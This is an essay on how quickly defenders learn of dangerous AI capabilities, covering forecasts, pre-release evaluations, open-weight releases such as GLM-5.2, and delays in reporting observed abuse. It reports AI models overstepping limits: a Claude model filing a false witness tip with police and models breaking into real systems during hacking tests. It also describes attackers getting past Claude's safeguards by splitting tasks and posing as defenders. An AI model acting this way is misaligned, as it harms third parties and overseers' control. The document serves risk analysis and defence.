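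Developers can allow for such errors by acting before they have proof. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI applied its safeguards for high hacking ability to that model without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, because it could not rule this out. A developer that does this doesn't need to know exactly when the capability appeared. But the policy helps only where the developer's safeguards can protect people, which is a serious limitation once others have the weights.

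### GLM-5.3 and the ability left in a public model

When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had been available to download since June under a licence that allowed people to modify it. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable on hacking tasks to the best closed models of four months earlier.

Z.ai's description of its new model, *GLM-5.3*, reports that it shares a base model with the earlier model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The company also writes that hacking ability developed faster than expected, with scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubling. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) presents the release as a bet that intensive post-training could improve coding and security performance without a larger base model.

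According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's training used more computation, more varied tasks and more practice environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Interconnects doubts that distillation, meaning training on the outputs of stronger American models, is the main reason for Chinese models' progress, although critics often say it is. Its reason is that a company cannot get practice environments, or the infrastructure to run them, by copying another model's answers.

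The claim that the two models share a base comes from Z.ai itself. The published weights offer some support, since both models have 753 billion parameters, but models with different bases could also be the same size. If the claim is right, anyone with comparable skill, practice tasks and hardware could probably have trained GLM-5.2 into something similar from June onwards, because its weights were online about two months before Z.ai announced the August capability.

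Goemans and colleagues might not count this as a non-model gain. They include improvements from adapting a model to a narrow use but exclude those from standard post-training, and Z.ai seems to have used standard methods on a larger scale. The classification makes little difference to defenders. A hospital that had judged the danger of GLM-5.2 from its June performance would have needed to revise that judgement in August, even though the base model was the same.

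### Discovery after the weights have spread

With an open-weight model, a late discovery can reduce a defender's usable window, A − K_i, to zero, because attackers can act on the news as soon as defenders can. Suppose a model's weights have been public since month 0, and in month 8 researchers publish a way of using it that makes it competent at hacking. Defenders and attackers read the same article, so the window is zero, and the developer cannot help because the weights are already public. A bank that needs five months to install protection stays exposed until month 13. If some attackers had already worked out the method in month 6, the window would be minus two months.

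GLM-5.3 left defenders slightly better off because its new ability required new weights, which Z.ai held back briefly while selected security partners tested the model. But Z.ai could do this only because it had done the training. A less cautious developer could have started from GLM-5.2 and published its results immediately. Interconnects argues that such precautions barely matter when open weights are on the way, because the least careful developer determines how far a capability spreads.

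The developer of a closed model can still limit access after a discovery. It can block certain requests, cap the budget for each task, restrict the ability to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. Suppose the month-8 discovery concerns a closed model, the developer blocks the new method within a week, and an open-weight equivalent is due in month 14. The bank is exposed for that week but finishes its work in month 13, a month before attackers get another chance.

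A developer can stop people from using a method on its closed model only if it hears of the method and the block works. Goemans and colleagues warn that malicious users who get around a closed model's safeguards may bring out abilities that nobody foresaw. Others may avoid those safeguards by applying the same method to an open-weight model. If extra computing time makes up for a weaker model, they can do this before open-weight models have nominally caught up with closed ones.

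A developer can also make a closed model more capable without releasing a new one. After AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the model. That version completed both of AISI's practice networks, including one that no model had completed before. AISI concludes that capability can jump noticeably between versions of a single model, so defenders cannot reliably tell from a model's name when a capability appeared.

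### The cost of bringing an ability out

An ability that nobody has brought out does no harm, and attackers may be just as unaware of it as defenders. Counting from the day the weights appeared would then make the defenders' position look worse than it was. Let c(t) be the lowest cost, at date t, of getting the ability from the models available. An attacker with a budget b can use the ability from the first date on which

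c(t) ≤ b

provided that the attacker also knows how. Until then A has not arrived, however long the weights have been public.

For some abilities c(t) is high. Few criminal groups could repeat what Z.ai did to produce GLM-5.3. The base model also limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, relied on models at or near the frontier. Besides paying for computing, attackers need people to sort the results. noze describes an experiment by CyberGym's creators in which an open search for flaws produced 759 crashes, from which people had to pick out 9 confirmed zero-days.

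Extra computing time, however, is cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker may need many attempts, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget per attempt is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra money only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who finds the budget with the lowest cost per success needs only a target worth more than that cost.

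Attackers also benefit from other people's work and spending. Z.ai paid to train GLM-5.3 for commercial reasons and then gave the weights away, and researchers publish scaffolds that anyone can reuse. Some attackers run their own experiments too. Goemans and colleagues point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code in autumn 2025. That group could learn what the model could do without waiting for a published evaluation.

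Even when attackers and defenders learn of an ability on the same day, they need different amounts of time to act on it. An attacker with a copy of the weights can try a published method that afternoon, while the bank still has five months of work ahead.

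## Do forecasts and published evaluations warn defenders in time?

Only a forecast can warn defenders before a capability exists. A published evaluation comes later but is harder to dismiss because it is based on tests of an actual model.

### OpenAI's forecast about biology

Toner cited a forecast by OpenAI as the start of the buffer for biology. It appears on page 17 of the *Deep research system card*, a technical document about a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI wrote there on February 25, 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to reach that level in the near future. The level is called "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities.

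OpenAI relied mainly on written tests. The tool scored up to 72 percent on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80 percent for the experts' consensus answers but above the scores of about four in five individual experts. On open questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 28 percent, compared with 42 percent for the median expert. A group of specialists who tried the tool thought it would not fully enable an average novice.

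OpenAI gave a second warning on June 18, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, had told Axios he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent 142 days after the first forecast, on July 17, and treated it as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), this was a precaution, and the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the same explanation for GPT-5 that August. More than a year later, the High rating for biology was still a precaution in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the company noted that laboratory studies might yet change its conclusion.

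The 142 days are therefore the time between OpenAI's forecast and its own later decision. They do not show when the capability first existed, and OpenAI has never announced that a model definitely crossed the threshold.

Experiments with people do not settle the question either. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that these models, which date from about the time OpenAI began to apply the High rating, had already made novices capable of the physical work.

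### Who acted on the forecast

OpenAI itself made the most use of the warning. By June 2025 it had put early versions of its new safeguards into several models, including o3, which it still rated below High. The safeguards included monitors that block suspicious biological requests and human review when the monitors flag something. OpenAI had the staff and money to act on its own prediction and didn't need anyone else's agreement.

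Outside the company, the response is harder to trace. The February document called for stronger physical security around materials that could contribute to a biological threat. In June, OpenAI added better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, earlier detection of new pathogens, and a July summit on biodefence for government researchers and non-profits. It later published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, and began a programme to give trusted partners AI tools for biological defence.

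Public measures such as the screening of orders can move slowly. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a screening framework in 2023, and an update was due in August 2025, six months after the forecast. CSIS found that the update was still unfinished a year after that deadline, despite the forecast.

Government and industry also had no established way to pass such warnings on. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where attacks are common and organisations already share information about them. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent centre where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange findings, starting with biology.

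### False alarms and the cost of acting early

Someone who acts on every forecast will sometimes pay for protection against a danger that comes years later or never. Suppose that protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L if an attack came. A defender who simply wants to keep expected costs down should buy it when the probability p of an attack, over the period the protection lasts, satisfies

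p > C/L

Suppose a hospital could spend $300,000 on a year's protection against a $3 million loss. The protection is worth buying if the chance of a successful attack is above 10 percent. After reading a forecast, the hospital's managers think there is a 20 percent chance that the capability will reach criminals within the year, and a 20 percent chance that criminals would then attack this hospital successfully. The combined chance is 4 percent, so they wait. If they later learn that anyone can download the capability, the first probability rises to 100 percent and the combined chance to 20 percent. The purchase now makes sense, even though they have learned nothing new about what the technology can do.

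So a hospital can take a forecast seriously and still reasonably refuse to spend the money. The same forecast may justify a cheaper measure. If the hospital could prevent a third of the loss for $30,000, for example by listing its most exposed machines and arranging to update them quickly, it should do so whenever the chance is above 3 percent.

A vague forecast makes even this calculation difficult. "In the near future" could mean this budget year or the one after next. Managers who have already spent money on one false alarm may also give the next forecast too low a probability. But a forecast that predicts a capability a year too early does little harm to a defender who needs two years to respond.

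### From test to publication

An outside evaluation of a closed model usually starts when the developer gives testers access to a nearly finished version. The testers send their findings to the developer, and the public often first sees them in the developer's report on the day of release. For GPT-5, METR received a first version of the model on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before OpenAI released it.

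The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that companies and testers have made public, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results by hand. These are the clearest cases:

| Model and release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
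| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
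| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Only the access to GPT-5 lasted nearly that long. The list may not be typical, because many models have no published testing time. It also includes testers who do different work, so it cannot show that testing times are shrinking overall.

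Several testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

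If evaluators have too little time with a model, defenders may get no findings from them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. AISI could not complete its planned tests of whether overseers can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

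Governments can also delay evaluations. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that AISI would normally have tested first. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American officials had finished their own tests (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Starting tests earlier would give testers more time without delaying a model's release. OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic had named Accenture as a partner the week before and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. In that announcement, Anthropic wrote that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

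Longer testing before release does not harm defenders if the developer withholds the model until testing ends. Once attackers can use the model, each further day of testing leaves everyone waiting for the result exposed. Testers can reduce this exposure by publishing a preliminary finding and correcting it later if necessary. OpenAI published a preliminary Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability and confirmed it after 25 days.

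### GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, without reporting any results from hacking tests. Two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | −131 |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 0 |
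| July 8 | CAISI completes its assessment | 22 |
| July 17 | AISI publishes its results | 31 |

The American result also apparently became public only on July 17, the release date CAISI (2026) gives for its summary. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8 but quotes Z.ai's market value as of July 17. For readers outside government, the delay was therefore 31 days, nine of them after CAISI had finished its work.

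CAISI spent some of the earlier days on work that testers can hardly skip. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and checked that the scores matched, to rule out errors in its setup. CAISI finished within 22 days, although it had no launch date to meet.

Both institutes found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at individual hacking tasks. Anyone following closed models could have known since February that AI had this level of ability. In July they learned that that ability was available to anyone who could download and run GLM-5.2's weights.

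The confirmation also gave defenders details they could not have inferred from Opus 4.6. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. Somewhat reassuringly, GLM-5.2 achieved only 21 percent of the possible steps on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, while Mythos Preview achieved 57 percent.

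If the invented bank, which needs five months to install protection, had treated the release of Opus 4.6 as its warning, it would have finished on July 5, after 19 days of exposure to users of the open weights. If it started on July 17, it would finish in mid-December, after six months of exposure.

The open equivalent arrived on June 16, but in February the bank could only have estimated that date from how far open models had trailed closed ones before. For an expensive project, its managers might reasonably have wanted the confirmation. Z.ai could have provided it sooner by sharing the weights with testers a month before publishing them, so that the results could appear on the day of release.

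### What makes a result usable

A hospital security manager who read both reports on July 17 would have found few specific tasks to assign. AISI repeated the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence. That advice is sound, but it already applied in June, and the manager could not have told from it which of the hospital's many postponed tasks had become urgent.

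To act, the hospital needs to know what kind of attack to expect, roughly when, and what would help. CSIS's list of what evaluators should state covers the threat well. It includes the harmful outcome, the type of attacker, the obstacle the model removes for that attacker, and the obstacles that remain. But CSIS does not ask evaluators for a date or for recommendations to the people at risk.

By this standard, OpenAI's forecast about biology was better than many test results. It named an attacker (a novice) and an outcome (a known biological threat), gave a rough date, and recommended guarding certain materials. But it appeared deep inside a document about a research tool, where a laboratory's safety officer was unlikely to see it.

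The August 7 warning about Astra named a kind of attack but gave outsiders little they could act on. OpenAI listed stricter controls on its own testing, better protection of the model's weights, pauses in some internal work, and tests by government agencies. It promised security advice only to outside organisations that would test the model.

Most scores are useful to defenders only after someone explains what they imply. In ExploitBench, a model receives an old version of the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, along with the repair for a known flaw, and tries to build an attack on the unrepaired version. GLM-5.2's score of 21 percent suggests that it can help an attacker who studies a published repair and targets people who have not installed it. A hospital could not act on the score alone, but it could be told to install browser updates within days instead of weeks,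 starting June 16.

Even a good translation of test results has limits, because tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. AISI notes that its practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI noted that players of hacking puzzles know a flaw exists and usually get a hint. In biology, Hersman cites a 2025 study in which leading models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

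The maintainer of a browser benefits much more from a description of a flaw that a model has just found than from a statement that models have become good at attacking browsers. Evaluations now produce such descriptions as a by-product. In one test, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into a working attack, then another 12 hours adapting it to the official version, which had more protections. OpenAI had the model write reports and fixes for the flaws it found and sent the findings to the maintainers, who learned both what the threat was and what to do about it.

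### Saturated and secret tests

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI measured 98.6 percent for GLM-5.2 and 99.5 percent for Mythos Preview. On CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. A reader who saw only the mathematics scores would have thought the two models equally capable.

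Tests of dangerous abilities saturate as well. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, so no later model can score higher. OpenAI has retired its older hacking tests for the same reason and is considering retiring two of the four tests that its High rating in biology depends on. Replacing a test partly restores the ability to measure progress, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, so outsiders tracking the trend have to start again.

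A perfect score may also partly reflect memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another published flaw from the following year, and exploited that instead. OpenAI found that its earlier deep research tool solved some hacking puzzles by looking up other people's solutions. Excluding those attempts lowered its success rate on professional-level puzzles from 29.6 to 17.7 percent.

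New flaws that no model has seen make a better test, but they are expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test. To make it, he would have to buy zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Keeping a test private prevents models from learning the answers, but also prevents outsiders from checking what it measures. The United States goes further in secrecy. A government order provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing that ability in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A classified result may be the most accurate available, but it leaves K_i unchanged for a hospital that never hears of it. Hersman suggests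 what intelligence agencies call tear lines, which are versions of a secret report with the sensitive parts removed so that more people can read them. A tear line for a hospital could leave out the test and keep the kind of attack, the expected date and the recommended precautions.

### Publishing quickly or holding back

Publication makes the defenders' date, K_i, earlier. It may also make the attackers' date, A, earlier if it teaches them something. Since the usable window is A − K_i, publishing sooner helps as long as it moves K_i earlier by more than it moves A.

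The case for publishing the GLM-5.2 finding quickly was strong. Attackers could download the model from June 16, and skilled ones could test it themselves without waiting for a government report. An early announcement might have given less informed criminals the idea, but Z.ai had already advertised the model as the strongest open one for programming, a fair hint that it might be good at hacking. Holding back the bare finding for nine days after July 8 probably kept little from attackers, but defenders with months of work ahead could have used those days.

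The fear that publishing will inform attackers is more convincing when it concerns methods. OpenAI based its biological safeguards on three detailed scenarios, each with a particular pathogen and attacker, and showed them only to selected outsiders. It also published a score from SecureBio's test of getting genetic fragments past screening. Astra gave the first answer to receive full marks, but OpenAI left out the strategy. A company that screens orders can learn from this that its methods may need work, but it would have to ask SecureBio or OpenAI privately to find out where.

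The law can discourage even private sharing. Hersman explains that export controls cover some information about weapons, so a company that shares a sensitive finding risks civil and criminal penalties and is often safer staying silent. She wants legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

In computer security, evaluators usually send the details of a flaw to the maintainer and publish only a general description. This protects users while the maintainer prepares a repair, but it also gives them an incomplete warning. Irregular found that Astra could exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cloud database, allowing someone without a password to read and change any of the data. OpenAI published this finding on September 3 without naming the product. A hospital that stores its records in a cloud database could not tell whether it was affected. Until the maintainer issued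 a repair, the most the hospital could do was keep backups and prepare to install the repair quickly.

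## How late is the first observed abuse as a warning?

A real attack is harder to dismiss than a forecast or a test score, because it shows that someone wanted to use the capability, obtained it and made it work outside a laboratory. But by then at least one attacker has access, so a defender who waits for the first observed abuse learns too late to prepare against that attacker. In that case K_i comes after A, and the usable window is negative.

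The warning can still help against people who do not have the capability yet. Suppose a few skilled groups can use it from month 0, the press reports their first attack in month 7, and an open-weight model gives it to everyone else in month 10. The hypothetical bank's window is minus seven months against the skilled groups and three months against everyone else. Since the bank needs five months to install protection, it finishes in month 12, two months after the open-weight model comes out.

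### From misuse to public warning

An abuse becomes a public warning in four steps. Someone misuses a model, someone else detects the harm or suspicious activity, an investigator works out that AI played a part, and somebody publishes the finding. Each step takes time, and many cases are never published.

Victims and model developers see different parts of an attack. A company may discover that someone has broken into its network but seldom learns what software the intruder used. The developer of a closed model can read the intruder's requests but may not know whether the attack worked. If the intruder runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else sees the requests, and investigators have to infer from the traces of the attack whether the intruder used AI.

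Even a developer that can read the requests may not recognise them as abuse. In September 2025 Google's investigators observed HONESTCUE, a malicious program that asks Google's Gemini model for code and uses it to fetch more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in its February edition, notes that the request would probably not look malicious on its own. Google published this description five months after observing the program.

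Attackers also spread their activity over many accounts. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes Chinese groups using one tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and trying another that automatically opens and cancels paid accounts. A ban then disrupts them little, and the developer sees only part of their activity.

### Google's AI-developed zero-day

On May 11, 2026, Google reported the first case where it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, prominent criminals were jointly planning to attack many organisations at once. They had a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, though they still needed a valid user name and password for each target. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped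 the attack before it began.

The investigators inferred the use of AI from the script itself. It was full of explanatory comments like those teachers write for students, and it had detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an attack, but it does not believe the model was Gemini.

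The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. A criminal could have found the flaw unaided and then asked a model to write the script, and the result would have looked much the same. To support its view of the discovery, Google points to the type of flaw. The tool's programmers had added an exception that accepted something without a necessary check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, and they tend to miss code that runs correctly but defeats its own purpose. Language models are getting better at finding such contradictions, so AI may plausibly have found this one, but human researchers find these flaws too.

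Google did not name the tool, the criminals or the model. It also did not say when the criminals found the flaw or when its own investigators found the script, so outsiders cannot tell how much time passed between the two. Not knowing the model also makes it harder to prepare, because a closed model's developer could try to block similar requests, while anyone with similar skill could repeat the work with an open-weight model.

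The news picked up errors as it spread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents. Its machine-written entry, *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), is dated one day after Google's report and attributes the exploit to groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google discussed such groups elsewhere in the report but attributed this exploit to criminals. A hospital that relied on the entry might have prepared for espionage instead of extortion.

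The finding also changed the picture Google had given in February, when its Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally alter the threat. That assessment concerned late 2025 and did not cover criminals, so the May report did not strictly contradict it. But anyone who had taken it as reassurance about attackers in general had reason to reconsider within three months. By May, Google was describing a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI, and it had analysed a suspected Chinese group's use of AI agents against a Japanese technology firm.

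Defenders already knew that AI could find zero-days, because Google's Big Sleep had done it. In May, they learned that criminals had probably started doing it too.

### Anthropic's espionage case

Attacks are much easier to attribute to AI when the attackers use a closed model and its developer notices. The best-documented example is the Chinese state-sponsored group that built a system around Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

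The group connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and had it do 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

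Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it identified them, and told the public on November 13, about two months after detection. A victim notified during those ten days could start repairing its network at least six weeks before other companies learned of the activity.

The full delay was longer than two months by an unknown amount, because Anthropic gives no date for the start of the campaign. It says only that the attackers' cover story worked for long enough to let them launch it. Anthropic also sees only how people use Claude. If the same group or another had done something similar with a different model that summer, this would not have been the first case.

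An earlier Anthropic case followed a similar timetable. In June 2025, the company identified a hacker who used Claude under much closer human direction, and it published its findings in August. Developers publish some cases later because they collect them into periodic reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, so readers may have learned of the oldest about nine months after it was disrupted. Disclosure of zero-days is often delayed further while the software's maker prepares a fix.

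Some of this time goes into checking the facts, but mistakes still happen. In its November announcement, Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The disclosure gave defenders no advance warning of attackers who could use Claude directly, and at most seven months' warning of those who had to wait for open weights. GLM-5.2, which matched a newer Claude model at individual hacking tasks, became available for download on June 16, 2026, 215 days after the announcement. An earlier open model may have been good enough, in which case defenders had less time. The bank could have used those seven months only if its managers had recognized that a report about Chinese spies was also a warning about criminals.

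### A developer's own incidents

Developers are most likely to notice misbehaviour quickly when it comes from their own model during their own tests, but even then it can take them months.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness, wrote that it recalled someone in the area who matched the description, and submitted the form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

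| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic had contacted them. The website had marked it as spam, so no detective ever received it. To a detective, the text would have looked like any other vague message from the public. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

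Detection took 72 of the 83 days of delay. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents generally start when a developer discovers one, so they would not have shortened those 72 days.

The tip was an accident, and nobody was trying to hide it. An attacker would try to hide misuse, which suggests that it can take longer to find. But a campaign against 30 organisations leaves far more traces than one short form, which is easy to overlook among everything a company's models do in a day.

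More serious incidents also surfaced late. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of such tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, but the search missed a batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that when Anthropic looked further, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another outside system in January. The public heard about that in September, about eight months later.

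### A model of the delay

Suppose attackers misuse a new capability r times a month from the day they get it. Each misuse has the same probability p of being a recognised case, meaning that someone detects it and attributes it to AI. Recognised cases then occur rp times a month on average, and the expected wait for the first one is

1/(rp)

If attackers misuse a capability twice a month (r = 2) and defenders have a 10% chance of recognising each case (p = 0.1), defenders recognise the first case after five months on average. They miss an average of (1 − p)/p = 9 cases before that. If publication takes another two months, the public learns of the misuse after seven months, and attackers will have misused the capability about four more times.

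The actual wait could differ a good deal from the average. The probability that t months pass without a recognised case is

e^(−rpt)

At these rates, there is a 37 percent chance that defenders observe no abuse for five months and a 9 percent chance that they observe none for a year. Five months without observed abuse is therefore weak evidence that nobody is misusing the capability.

More frequent misuse brings the warning sooner but does not reduce the number of earlier victims. At 20 misuses a month, the expected wait falls to two weeks, but investigators still recognise only one case in ten, so on average they miss nine before recognising the first. Better detection reduces both the wait and the number of missed cases. If investigators recognise half of all cases (p = 0.5), the expected wait at the original rate is one month, and they miss only one case on average.

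The numbers are invented, and the model makes several assumptions:

- Misuse starts at its full rate as soon as attackers have access. In practice it probably starts slowly and grows, which makes the wait longer.
- Investigators recognise a case immediately or never. If recognition took 72 days, as with the police tip, the public would hear after more than nine months instead of seven.
- The chance of recognition is the same for every case and does not depend on the others. A single group may use one method everywhere, so that investigators recognise all of its attacks or none.

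The first recognised case can also lead defenders to others, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Several more warnings may therefore follow soon after the first, though the first comes no earlier.

We cannot work out p from the counts developers publish. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, or nearly 70 a month. If we treat each ban as one recognised misuse, that figure is an estimate of rp, but the recognised cases could be half of all misuse or a hundredth. The bans do show that investigators often recognise familiar kinds of misuse. The long wait in the model applies to a new kind, which few attackers have tried and no investigator has learned to recognise.

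### How long zero-day attacks used to go unnoticed

Older research on computer security gives some idea of how low p can be and how long detection can take. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, searched records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers. They started with flaws that were already public and looked for malicious files that had exploited them before disclosure.

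They found 18 such flaws. The attacks on them lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted about two and a half years. Investigators had previously known of zero-day attacks on only 7 of the 18, or about 39 percent.

The study's data predate modern language models, and security companies now have better detection tools. But the study could find only flaws that eventually became public, so it left out any attacks that were still secret. It also measured only how long attackers went undiscovered, while an investigator looking for AI abuse has to find the attack and also establish what role AI played.

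### Fraud, intrusions and biology

Victims of fraud usually find out, because their money is gone. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said an employee of a multinational company had paid out about $25 million after a video call with computer-generated imitations of colleagues. The employee became suspicious and checked with head office, and the case was international news within weeks. Fake images of real people also tend to be discovered quickly if someone posts them publicly, since the people shown, or their friends, can object.

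The difficult step with written fraud is attributing it to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that people have long recognised deceptive emails by their poor grammar and awkward phrasing, which language models can remove. A victim who loses money to a fluent email knows about the fraud but not whether a person or a model wrote the email. Recorded fraud might therefore rise for some time before anyone could show that AI was the cause.

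Intruders, unlike fraudsters, often benefit from staying hidden after they succeed. A spy wants to keep reading a company's files for as long as possible. Extortionists eventually announce themselves to demand payment, so their victims learn of the attack sooner, though they may not learn how the intruders got in.

In biology, the first successful misuse could be a catastrophe. The first victims of a new kind of email fraud might lose some money, and everyone else could learn from it to be careful, but an engineered pathogen could spread around the world before investigators had established that the outbreak was deliberate, let alone that AI had helped. Protection that takes years to build would not be ready in time if work on it began only after the outbreak.

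A failed attack would be a less harmful warning, but people may not notice it. *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes how the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Residents complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, apparently because the cult had used a strain made to vaccinate animals. The authorities learned what had happened only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

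Invented rates for the three fields show how differently the model behaves:

| Type of misuse | Misuses per month (r) | Chance of recognition (p) | Expected wait for first recognised case | Average number unrecognised before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 0.05 | 6 days | 19 |
| Hidden intrusions | 2 | 0.1 | 5 months | 9 |
| Biological attacks | 0.01 | 0.9 | About 9 years | 0.1 |

In the last row, almost every attack is recognisable, but the first observed abuse still comes too late to warn its first victims. A policy of waiting for evidence would look sensible during the nine years before it, when no abuse is observed.

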